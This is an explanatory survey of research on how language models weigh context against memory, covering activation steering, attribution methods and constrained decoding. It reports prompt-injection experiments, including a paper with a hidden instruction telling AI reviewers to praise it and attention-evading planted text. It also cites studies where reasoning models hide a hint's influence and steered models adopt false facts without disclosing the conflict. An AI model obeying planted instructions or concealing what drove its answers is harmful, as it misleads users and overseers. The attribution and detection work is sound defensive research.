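In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) examined a model's internals to find what determines whether it answers from the document or from memory. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in one instruction. In one pair, both prompts contain the sentence "The capital of France is London" and ask for the capital of France. The correct answer is London when the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and Paris when it is "Ignore the context". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples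 of this task and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

The model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. While the model processed one prompt of a pair, Minder and colleagues overwrote some of the activations at the last token with those from the other prompt. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 reliably switched the answer, whichever prompt they started from. But the answer from the context became readable in the activations only after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to carry the choice of source, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from that source.

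Minder and colleagues then searched for a much smaller change with the same effect, and found a single direction in layer 16. If h is the activation and u is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, h splits into a part along u and a part at right angles to it. The intervention replaces only the part along u:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

They set c to 6 for the context and −6 for memory. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If u = (1, 0) and h = (2, 5), setting c to −6 gives h' = (−6, 5). The first number is now the setting for memory, and the 5, which represents everything else in the activation, stays the same.

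With the instruction deleted from the prompt and only this value set by hand, the trained model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction. Using the same direction, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never trained on the task, scored 73%, far more than with written instructions. This suggests that the model could already switch between sources and that the training mainly taught it when to do so. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% unless the prompt included worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

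Their intervention is a form of activation steering, which means editing a model's activations while it runs. In a more common form, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that bring out opposite behaviours and subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other. They then multiply the difference v by a chosen strength m and add it to the model's activations h, giving h' = h + mv. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who uses a closed model through an API can't do it.

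In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used steering to make models follow retrieved documents. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions whose documents contained altered facts. When a question needed only one fact, the model gave the document's answer 35.3% of the time unaided, 70.9% with steering, 70.4% with a prompt designed for the same purpose, and 77.5% with both. Steering had a larger advantage over the prompt when a question required a chain of several altered facts (53.3% versus 30.0%).

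Their examples also show that steering can stop a model from disclosing a conflict. When a document named John Williams as the composer of the *Titanic* score, the unsteered model replied that it was James Horner, not Williams as the context said. The steered model credited Williams without mentioning the conflict. In another example, the steered model gave the currency of the United Kingdom as the Swedish krona. Anand and colleagues count these replies as successes because they match the document. By the standard of Luo and colleagues, steering made the *Titanic* reply worse, because the model stopped correcting the document's error and adopted it without saying so.

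### Context as evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a theory that covers both context and steering. They treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence. In their account, context supplies the evidence and steering shifts the prior.

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. If a belief has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 0 corresponds to 50% and negative values to less. The contributions add up:

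$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples in the context, and m is the steering strength. The coefficient γ sets how much the examples count, and the coefficient a sets how much steering counts. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add √N, and that steering adds 2. The probability of the new behaviour is then:

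| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

Steering adds 10 points to the probability when there are no examples and 38 points when there are four or sixteen. It also cuts the number of examples needed to reach 50% from sixteen to four. A small change in the text or the steering can therefore have a sudden effect if the model is close to the threshold.

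Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a personality such as narcissism, steered it at various strengths, and measured how often its own answers fit that personality. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula describes averages over many contexts, and it fails when steering is very strong.

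False documents were not part of that test, but several findings about them fit the theory. A fact that the model has met often in training should have a stronger prior and be harder to dislodge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sorted 450 facts by how many people view the relevant Wikipedia page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gave its own answer and then read a sentence with a false one. It switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure facts and 71.7% of the best known. When it had not given its own answer first, it followed the false sentence about 99% of the time. (It knew only 52% of the answers unaided, so some of this was ignorance rather than deference.)

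More evidence should also have more effect. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) increased the contradicting context from one unit to eight, apparently counted in passages. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the context rose from 49.4% to 73.5%, and the share that matched its memory fell from 33.7% to 17.1%. The log-odds of a context answer over a memory answer were 0.38, 0.58, 0.89 and 1.46 with one, two, four and eight units. Each doubling raised the log-odds by more than the one before, but by less than twice as much. The formula predicts this pattern, but four points are a weak test of it.

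The quality of the text also affects how readily models follow a document, which may explain why older studies seemed to contradict each other. According to Jeripity Venkata, one found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, and another found that they followed the document about 96% of the time. The first swapped names in existing passages, which left inconsistencies, while the second used new, fluent passages. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) offers support for this explanation. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a single false sentence, all 31 models tested gave the false answer more often.

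Other results from the same experiments are hard to explain as updating on evidence, because unrelated text and changes in wording had large effects. Fouilhé and colleagues put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between a false sentence about a country's capital and the question. The rate of false answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, but fell by up to 39 percentage points in some newer models. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B relied on its memory by 95 percentage points. The Bayesian formula is useful for predicting the effect of adding more of the same kind of context, but not the effect of changing the wording.

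### One switch or several?

Minder and colleagues suggested that a single direction might be a fundamental mechanism for choosing between context and memory. If so, it should work for many kinds of conflict. Lou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by taking a direction from one dataset of factual conflicts and applying it unchanged to others. The results for Llama-3.1-8B varied widely across datasets. Steering towards memory raised the share of answers based on memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on one, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another.

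Steering towards context raised the model's score from 62% to 82% on a benchmark that rewards answers based on deliberately false retrieved documents. It helped much less with following written rules, raising scores from 33.6% to 35.0% on one benchmark and from 14.5% to 14.9% on another. Those gains are about the size of the reported margins of error. Steering a model to rely on retrieved documents therefore won't necessarily make it much better at following a system prompt or an AGENTS.md file.

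Much of the direction also seems to have little to do with conflict and may simply represent whether the model is using any context at all. Lou and colleagues built comparison directions from contexts that agreed with the model or were irrelevant to the question. These pointed nearly the same way as the direction built from conflicts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 would mean identical directions. On the dataset with the largest effect, they raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 72.6% and 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the conflict direction.

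In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found that three models with one or two billion weights were much easier to steer towards copying from the context than back to their memory. This also suggests that the model doesn't choose between the two with a simple switch, which should be about as easy to flip either way. A steering strength of 3 was enough to make a model copy from the context, and it worked at several positions in the input. Returning the model to its memory took a strength of 30, worked only at the words of the false answer, and made the output much less fluent. At that position, steering appears to work by disrupting the model's attention to the false answer.

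"Easier" here means requiring less force, not succeeding more often. On one dataset, steering restored Gemma2-2B's remembered answer in up to 66% of cases but induced copying in at most 34%. However, the two tests weren't equally hard, because the copying test used vague sentences that mentioned the false answer without connecting it to the question.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some researchers had classified certain heads as "memory heads" and others as "context heads", but Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gaotang Li and others in which heads switched between these roles after slight changes in the conflict. Intervening on a single head may therefore not reliably push the model towards either source.

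This counts against the idea that a few fixed parts of the network make the choice, but it doesn't refute the result of Minder and colleagues. A layer's activation combines the output of many heads, so its value along one direction could mean the same thing even when different heads produce it. Lou and colleagues call their direction a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism, and the evidence supports that description. Researchers can use the direction to steer a model, but they can't assume that the model makes the choice this way when they aren't steering it.

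### Better answers, weaker dependence on the document

Developers can also shift this balance by accident, through training meant only to improve answers. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model supplies probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. They trained Qwen3-4B as the student to answer questions about scientific papers supplied in the context.

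Xu and colleagues tested the student on each original paper and on a copy in which they changed the one fact that determined the answer. They also deleted the relevant evidence to see whether the student would decline to answer. The last column of the table shows results for a modified training method they designed. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | Standard distillation | Training on paired papers |
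|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Kept the old answer after the edit | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Claims in the reply that the paper supported | 69.8 | 57.0 | 65.4 |

The third row measures what Xu and colleagues call evidence bypass, in which the model answers correctly from the original paper, then gives the same answer when the paper is changed to support a different one. The rate covers only questions that the model got right on the original. Per 100 questions asked, cases of bypass rose from about 10 before training to 19 after standard distillation, while correct answers that the model dropped when the paper changed fell from about 39 to 34. A developer who checked accuracy only on the original papers would therefore have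 seen an improvement.

This is probably because the paper and the student's existing preference often favor the same answer in ordinary training, so a student can do well by strengthening its preference instead of reading more carefully. Consistent with this explanation, distillation raised the bypass rate by about 5 points where the student's prior preference was weakest and by about 20 where it was strongest.

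The safety classifiers that kept flagging a text after researchers had deleted the violated rule have a similar weakness and a similar remedy. Xu and colleagues paired each training question with two versions of a paper that supported different answers, so that no single remembered answer could be right for both. This recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on edited papers and kept most of the gain on the originals. Showing the teacher which passage contained the answer worked better, raising accuracy to 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones and reducing bypass to 14.8%. But that method requires someone to mark the passage for every training question.

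### Why no fixed setting works

Xu and colleagues treat the document as the authority, so they count it as a failure when a model keeps its old answer after the document changes. Luo and colleagues use documents known to be false, and count it as a failure when a model gives up its old answer because of one. Each criterion is right for its own test, but in use a model meets both kinds of document. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained while Argentina held the men's football World Cup. It should accept a report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, but not every false statement that someone slips into its context.

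Suppose a model faces 100 conflicts between a document and its own memory, where the document is right in 80 and the memory in the other 20. If the model follows a fixed share q of the documents regardless of their content, it will get 80q + 20(1 − q) answers right on average. That is 80 if it always follows the document, 20 if it never does, and 50 if it does so half the time, so mixing the two is worse than always following the more reliable source. If the documents were right in only 30 of the 100 conflicts, the best fixed policy would be to ignore them all.

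Real models do better than this because they are more likely to follow plausible documents. But steering with a fixed strength doesn't make them better at telling true from false. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it adds the same amount to the log-odds every time. If a model follows true documents 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) and false ones 27% of the time (log-odds of −1), steering that adds 2 would raise these rates to 98% and 73%. The model's accuracy would rise by 10 points on true documents and fall by 46 on false ones.

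Steering can reduce accuracy even when no document contradicts the model. Lou and colleagues applied their fixed settings to questions without a contradicting document, all of which the unsteered model had answered correctly. Depending on the dataset, accuracy fell to 86–92% with steering towards context and to 81–98% with steering towards memory.

A written instruction can move some models just as far, and it's easier to change between requests. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentences about 100 facts. When told to answer only from the document, all five followed it 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

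If a model obeys such instructions, its operator can therefore choose which source it follows in one sentence, and anyone who reads the prompt can see the choice. But the operator has to know which sources deserve trust. A library can reasonably tell its assistant to believe the library's own opening-hours page, and a company might do the same for a curated collection such as a knowledge graph. Neither could safely give that instruction for arbitrary web pages. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but hasn't tested whether this would work against an attacker.

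When nobody knows in advance which source is right, the model can report the disagreement. In the stab-wound case, it could draft the protocol with the procedure it believes is correct and note that the pasted article recommends a different one. A doctor could then check both, perhaps with a tool that finds the passage behind each claim. An agent working alone may have no one to read the warning before it acts, so it would have to pause and ask, or choose a source itself.

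## ContextCite: finding the passage that produced an answer

Many chatbots list sources beside their answers. A listed source may support an answer even if the model didn't use it, and the model may have based the answer on a passage that doesn't support it.

Suppose the library's information page contains the sentence "Last admission to the reading room is at four", and the assistant tells a visitor that the room closes at four, when it actually closes at five. A search for text that supports this answer would find nothing, but a search for its cause should find the sentence about last admission, which the model misread. The staff could then reword it. A passage can also support an answer without causing it. If a visitor asks when *Moby-Dick* came out, a catalogue record with the date 1851 supports the model's answer, but the model might have given the same answer without the record.

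*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an answer, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to give it. The method, developed at MIT, does contributive attribution. It works on an answer the model has already given and requires no further training.

### From random deletions to scores

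The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into passages, usually single sentences.
2. Keep each passage with probability one half and delete the others.
3. Run the model on what remains and compute the probability of its original answer, without generating a new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random choices, typically for 32 runs in all.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the list of kept passages. The weight of each passage is its influence score.

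The linear model works with log-odds, the same scale as in the formula for context and steering, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. It has the form

$$\text{log-odds} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

where vⱼ is 1 if passage j is present and 0 if it is absent, wⱼ is the passage's weight, and b is the estimated log-odds with every passage deleted. The fitting procedure, called lasso, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant passages to exactly zero.

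Take three passages and the answer "The reading room closes at four":

- A: "Last admission to the reading room is at four."
- B: "Staff start tidying the reading room at four."
- C: "The café sells sandwiches."

Five runs might give these results:

| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 95% | 3 |
| A, B | 95% | 3 |
| A, C | 73% | 1 |
| B, C | 12% | −2 |
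| C | 2% | −4 |

Deleting A lowers the log-odds by 5, deleting B lowers them by 2, and deleting C doesn't change them. The weights are therefore 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and b is −4. (The penalty would make the fitted weights slightly smaller.) If only A remains, a case not in the table, the model predicts log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%.

As with steering, the same change in log-odds can mean different changes in probability. Deleting B lowers the probability by 22 percentage points when A is present and by 10 when A is absent.

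Thirty-two runs can be enough even for long contexts, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context had 98 sentences and two of them accounted for most of the effect. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of influential passages, but only with the logarithm of the total number of passages.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the causes to check whether a statement was supported. They gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring passages and asked whether its statement followed from them. The model judged its own answers more accurately this way than with the whole context. In the library example, this check could catch the error, since the sentence about last admission doesn't give the room's closing time.

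### Measuring the quality of the scores

Researchers usually judge such scores by two measures. The first, the top-k log-probability drop, is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring passages are deleted. In the example, deleting A gives a drop of ln 0.95 − ln 0.12, or about 2.1. A method that wrongly ranked B first would get a drop of only about 0.3.

The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests predictions about many deletions. It adds up the scores of the passages in each random subset, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. A correlation of 1 means that both put the subsets in the same order. Over the four combinations of A and B, the correct weights score 1, and swapping the two weights would give 0.8.

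On both measures, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat every alternative that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested. The alternatives included ranking passages by their similarity to the answer and by the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Ranking by attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

### Repeated passages and familiar facts

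In a linear model, each passage has the same effect whatever else is present, which is wrong when two passages say the same thing. Suppose the answer has log-odds of 3 if either or both passages are present, and −4 if neither is. Leave-one-out, a simpler method that deletes one passage at a time, would give both a score of zero, because the other copy always remains. ContextCite does better because it deletes both in about a quarter of its runs. Without the penalty, it would give each a weight of 3.5. But the fitted model would then predict that deleting one copy lowers the answer's probability from 99% to 78%, when it actually stays at 95%.

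More copies make this worse. With five copies, only one run in 32 deletes them all on average, and there is a 36% chance that none of the 32 runs deletes them all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting a few runs aside and checking whether the fitted model predicts their results.

The other difficulty arises when the model already knows the answer. If the model gives an answer 88% of the time without any passages, a passage that raises this to 95% gets a weight of about 1, however clearly it states the fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) studies this by comparing models before and after training on some of the relevant text. Its benchmark has 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the training text and three from text held back from training.

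Trinh and colleagues ran ContextCite and three other methods on three models. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores generally fell after training for ContextCite and the two other methods that use the answer's probability. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training text, but the best result was 52%, barely above chance.

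Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but a low score can be correct for what ContextCite measures. If the answer stays the same when a passage is deleted, the passage wasn't necessary for it. It would still be a mistake to discard the passage as irrelevant, because a person may need it to check the answer. The test of passage origins is also hard to interpret, because its labels record whether a passage was in the training text, not whether the model relied on memory for that answer. But the study does identify a real gap in the two standard measures. Both delete text, which leaves the knowledge in the model's weights untouched, so they can't reveal when the model relies on that knowledge.

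### Cost and accuracy of later methods

Two later methods from Pennsylvania State University are designed for long contexts. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches by elimination. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, for example, it scores ten groups of 20, keeps the best five groups, splits each in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. This takes about six rounds. Each group's score depends on how much it raises the answer's probability when combined with other passages. TracLLM averages only the largest of these increases, because a passage may matter only when certain others are present. For instance, "Alice is taller than Bob" supports "Alice is taller than Charlie" only alongside "Bob is taller than Charlie".

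*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead of deletions. For each passage, it averages the attention weights from the answer to the five most-attended tokens, which filters out noise from the rest. Passages that lead to the same answer split the attention between them, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages to reduce the number of competing passages that appear together.

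In their main experiment, Wang, Geng and colleagues planted text in long contexts for Llama-3.1-8B. They planted instructions in contexts averaging about 11,000 words, and false documents among 50 retrieved texts. Each method then picked the five passages it ranked as most responsible for the resulting answer. The table shows the share of those picks that were planted and the time per answer.

| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds | False documents | Seconds |
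|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own citations | 22% | 2 | 68% | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| ContextCite | 72% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

Leave-one-out did badly because each context contained five texts planted for the same purpose, so deleting one made little difference. Having several such texts also favours running the model on each passage alone, which nearly matches TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation. That method would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, which needs more than one passage to answer.

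The table probably overstates how long ContextCite usually takes. Leave-one-out needed 192 seconds for roughly 112 passages, so ContextCite probably made well over 200 deletion runs in its 411 seconds, instead of 32. Fewer runs would take less time, but with five copies they would probably be less accurate.

The most accurate method also depends on the measure. On questions about Wikipedia articles, Trinh and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score of 0.90 for ContextCite and 0.67 for TracLLM with Qwen3-32B. On their cybersecurity questions, they instead measured how much of the full context's benefit to accuracy remained when they kept only each method's top three of six passages. TracLLM's passages preserved all of it, and ContextCite's preserved 78%.

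AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which companies don't release for closed models. Wang, Geng and colleagues instead ran Llama-3.1-8B on the closed model's context and answer. With GPT-5's answers, this found 92% of the planted instructions. The method shows which passages Llama connects with the answer, so it may be good enough for finding a blatant instruction but is weaker evidence about a subtle influence on GPT-5.

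None of these experiments guarantees accuracy on a new context. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove an error bound for an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out score at once. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on the error allowed, not the length of the context. The proof assumes that the effects of deleting several tokens together are limited in a particular way, and their experiments used a model with one billion weights. Even a perfect estimate would still have leave-one-out's problem with repeated passages.

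### Influence through intermediate text

All these methods can miss influence that reaches a statement through an earlier part of the reply. Suppose a passage gives the year a library opened, and the model writes, "The library opened in 1990. It is 36 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it keeps the first one in place. Deleting the passage has little effect because the model can still calculate the age from the first sentence.

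Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, handle this with a method called CAGE. For every generated sentence, it scores the influence of each sentence in the prompt and each earlier sentence in the reply. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the paths. If the first sentence of the reply depends 80% on the passage and 20% on the question, and the second depends 90% on the first and 10% on the question, the passage's influence on the second is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With all the direct influences in a matrix A, the total influences are

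$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received roughly their fair share of influence. CAGE raised this proportion by 40% on average over methods that ignore intermediate text, and by 134% in the best case, from 0.20 to 0.46. The highest value for any model was 0.64, so CAGE still gave many necessary sentences too much or too little influence. CAGE also did better in every deletion test they report. They did not compare it with ContextCite. CAGE also discards negative scores, so it ignores passages that made an answer less likely.

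### Finding a planted passage afterwards

An operator who discovers a manipulated answer can use these methods to find the text responsible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, but the rate varied by attack type. It was about 99% for 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and 85% and 90% for two sets of about 20 examples each on Phi-3-mini.

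Deleting the passages AttnTrace ranks highest also stops most of these attacks. Across 12 models, planted instructions succeeded 38% to 86% of the time, but at most 3% of the time after Wang, Geng and colleagues deleted the five top-ranked passages. In another test, they optimised the planted text to attract little attention while still controlling the answer. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time, but AttnTrace found the text in every successful case. Each context contained only one planted text, so this result doesn't rule out stronger adaptive attacks.

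AttnTrace also tests a real case, a research paper with a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to praise it. GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the 18,350-word text and ranked the segment containing the instruction first.

A model's own citations are much less reliable for this purpose. They identified planted instructions far less often than they identified false documents, and Wang, Zou and colleagues note that a planted instruction can also direct the model to cite the wrong text.

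A high score doesn't prove that a passage is malicious. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. That sentence caused the model to refuse even without the planted text.

These methods also don't prevent the first attack, because they need an output to explain. AttnTrace is meant to be used after someone has noticed a bad output. If an agent has sent a confidential file by then, finding the web page responsible won't undo the leak, but it can help the operator remove the page before it affects anyone else.

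Software could run the trace before releasing each output and pass the top passages to an attack detector. Wang, Geng and colleagues tried this with DataSentinel, a detector that had flagged every long context as an attack. Running it on only the top three passages cut its false-alarm rate to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of the attacks. Each trace also takes 10 to 20 seconds, which is too long for many live agents, although running the samples in parallel would shorten the delay.

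### Whether written reasoning admits a hint

Reading the model's written reasoning would take less computation than deleting passages. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that diagnoses agents' failures this way. A language model reads the record of a failed task and looks for remarks such as "According to the KB", which point to the knowledge base as the source of an error. It identified the step that caused the failure in 72.7% of test cases. Those cases were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how reliably a real agent's reasoning shows which sources it used.

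*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this more directly on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. Young examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and next lowest for those that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users (53.9%). An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

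These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so users who see only the answer learn much less. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. The gap may have a simpler explanation, since final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword match can also show only that the model mentioned a hint, not that it admitted being influenced by it.

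A model may also be more likely to disclose a harmful hint than a helpful one. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same is true of ordinary documents, a model's written reasoning will be more useful for tracing a bad answer to a planted passage than for finding the page a correct answer came from.

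## JSON schemas: forcing the form of a model's output

Constrained decoding shapes an answer while the model is generating it, whereas ContextCite traces a finished answer. Each time the software picks a token, it blocks every token that would break a required format, as when the library's software allowed only "Yes" and "No". Developers mostly use constrained decoding to produce text that other programs can read, usually in JSON, a format that stores information as named fields with values.

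A JSON schema specifies which fields an output must have and what values they can take. Suppose the library's assistant sends room bookings to a calendar program. The schema requires a "room" field, which must be "reading" or "meeting", and an "hours" field, which must be a whole number from 1 to 4. A valid booking looks like this:

`{"room": "reading", "hours": 2}`

The library could put the schema in the prompt and check each reply. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models this way in August 2026, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed the check. In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of marker lines used to display code. Removing the fence fixed 48.0% of these. The rest also broke another rule, usually a limit on length.

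### From a schema to a set of allowed tokens

To enforce a schema, software first turns it into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid output and nothing else. The library's grammar would have three rules:

- A booking is `{"room": ROOM, "hours": HOURS}`.
- ROOM is `"reading"` or `"meeting"`.
- HOURS is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

A parser then tracks where the unfinished output stands in the grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an early system in which the parser takes the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. After `{"room": "`, for example, it returns only tokens that begin "reading" or "meeting".

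Besides those two words, the allowed tokens may include "read", "r", or a token that combines the end of a word with the closing quotation mark, if the model's vocabulary contains them. A token can cover several symbols of the grammar or only part of one. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), this mismatch is the main source of complexity in such systems.

For a schema as simple as the library's, the software can use a finite automaton instead of a full parser. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines a finite automaton as a set of states with a start state, some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and token. An output is valid if its tokens lead from the start state to an accepting state. Formats with unlimited nesting, such as lists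 inside lists, need a parser that tracks how many brackets are still open.

The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest. If p is the model's probability for token t in context c, the new probability q is

$$q(t \mid c) = \frac{p(t \mid c)}{Z} \ \text{ if } t \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ if not}$$

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. In the earlier "Yes" or "No" example, Z was 0.98.

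Masking adds little to the running time if the software is well built. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two common engines on five small models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed four of the models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average (19.5 seconds for the slowest schema) and slowed four of the models by 9% to 13%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a newer engine that finds the valid tokens in one pass through the parser's stack and runs almost as fast as unmasked generation. It needs some preparation for each grammar and vocabulary. The allowed tokens can also come from sources other than a schema, such as the paths in a knowledge graph.

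Masking one token at a time works only for models that generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so choices that are valid separately can be invalid together. In Dang and Ermon's example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that picks each character independently could produce "..". Their algorithm chooses the tokens for these positions jointly. It raised the accuracy of one such model, Dream-7B, from 63.9% to 71.5% on a function-calling test and took less than 5% more time.

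### How masking distorts the model's preferences

The mask allows a token if at least one valid ending can follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. This can greatly change which valid output the model produces.

Suppose the model begins its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, the only valid ending has a probability of 0.01. After B, the only valid ending has a probability of 0.9.

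| Output | Without masking | Share of valid outputs | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its valid ending | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B and its valid ending | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |
| Anything invalid | 0.901 | – | 0% |

Among valid outputs, the model assigns much more probability to B. But masking produces the A string nine times out of ten, because once the software has picked A, it raises the probability of the only valid ending from 0.01 to 1. This rescaling discards the low probability, which was a sign that A was a bad start.

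*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with words. A model assigns the highest probabilities to "great" and "huge" as the next word, but the grammar forbids both. The software picks "real" instead, and the output becomes "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed the correct output, "major success".

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can fix this by multiplying each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it wrote freely after that token. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, which rescale to the correct 9% and 91%. In practice, nobody can compute that chance exactly, because it is a sum over every possible continuation.

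Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The software lets the model write without a mask and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the right proportions, but it would take about ten attempts on average in the example and far more under a strict grammar. Other methods approximate the correction:

- **ASAp** draws samples repeatedly and uses them to adjust the probabilities. Two related methods, MCMC and CARS, also sample and correct.
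- **Sequential Monte Carlo** develops several partial outputs at once and reweights them as it goes.
- **Ctrl-G** pairs the model with a simpler one for which the sum can be computed exactly.
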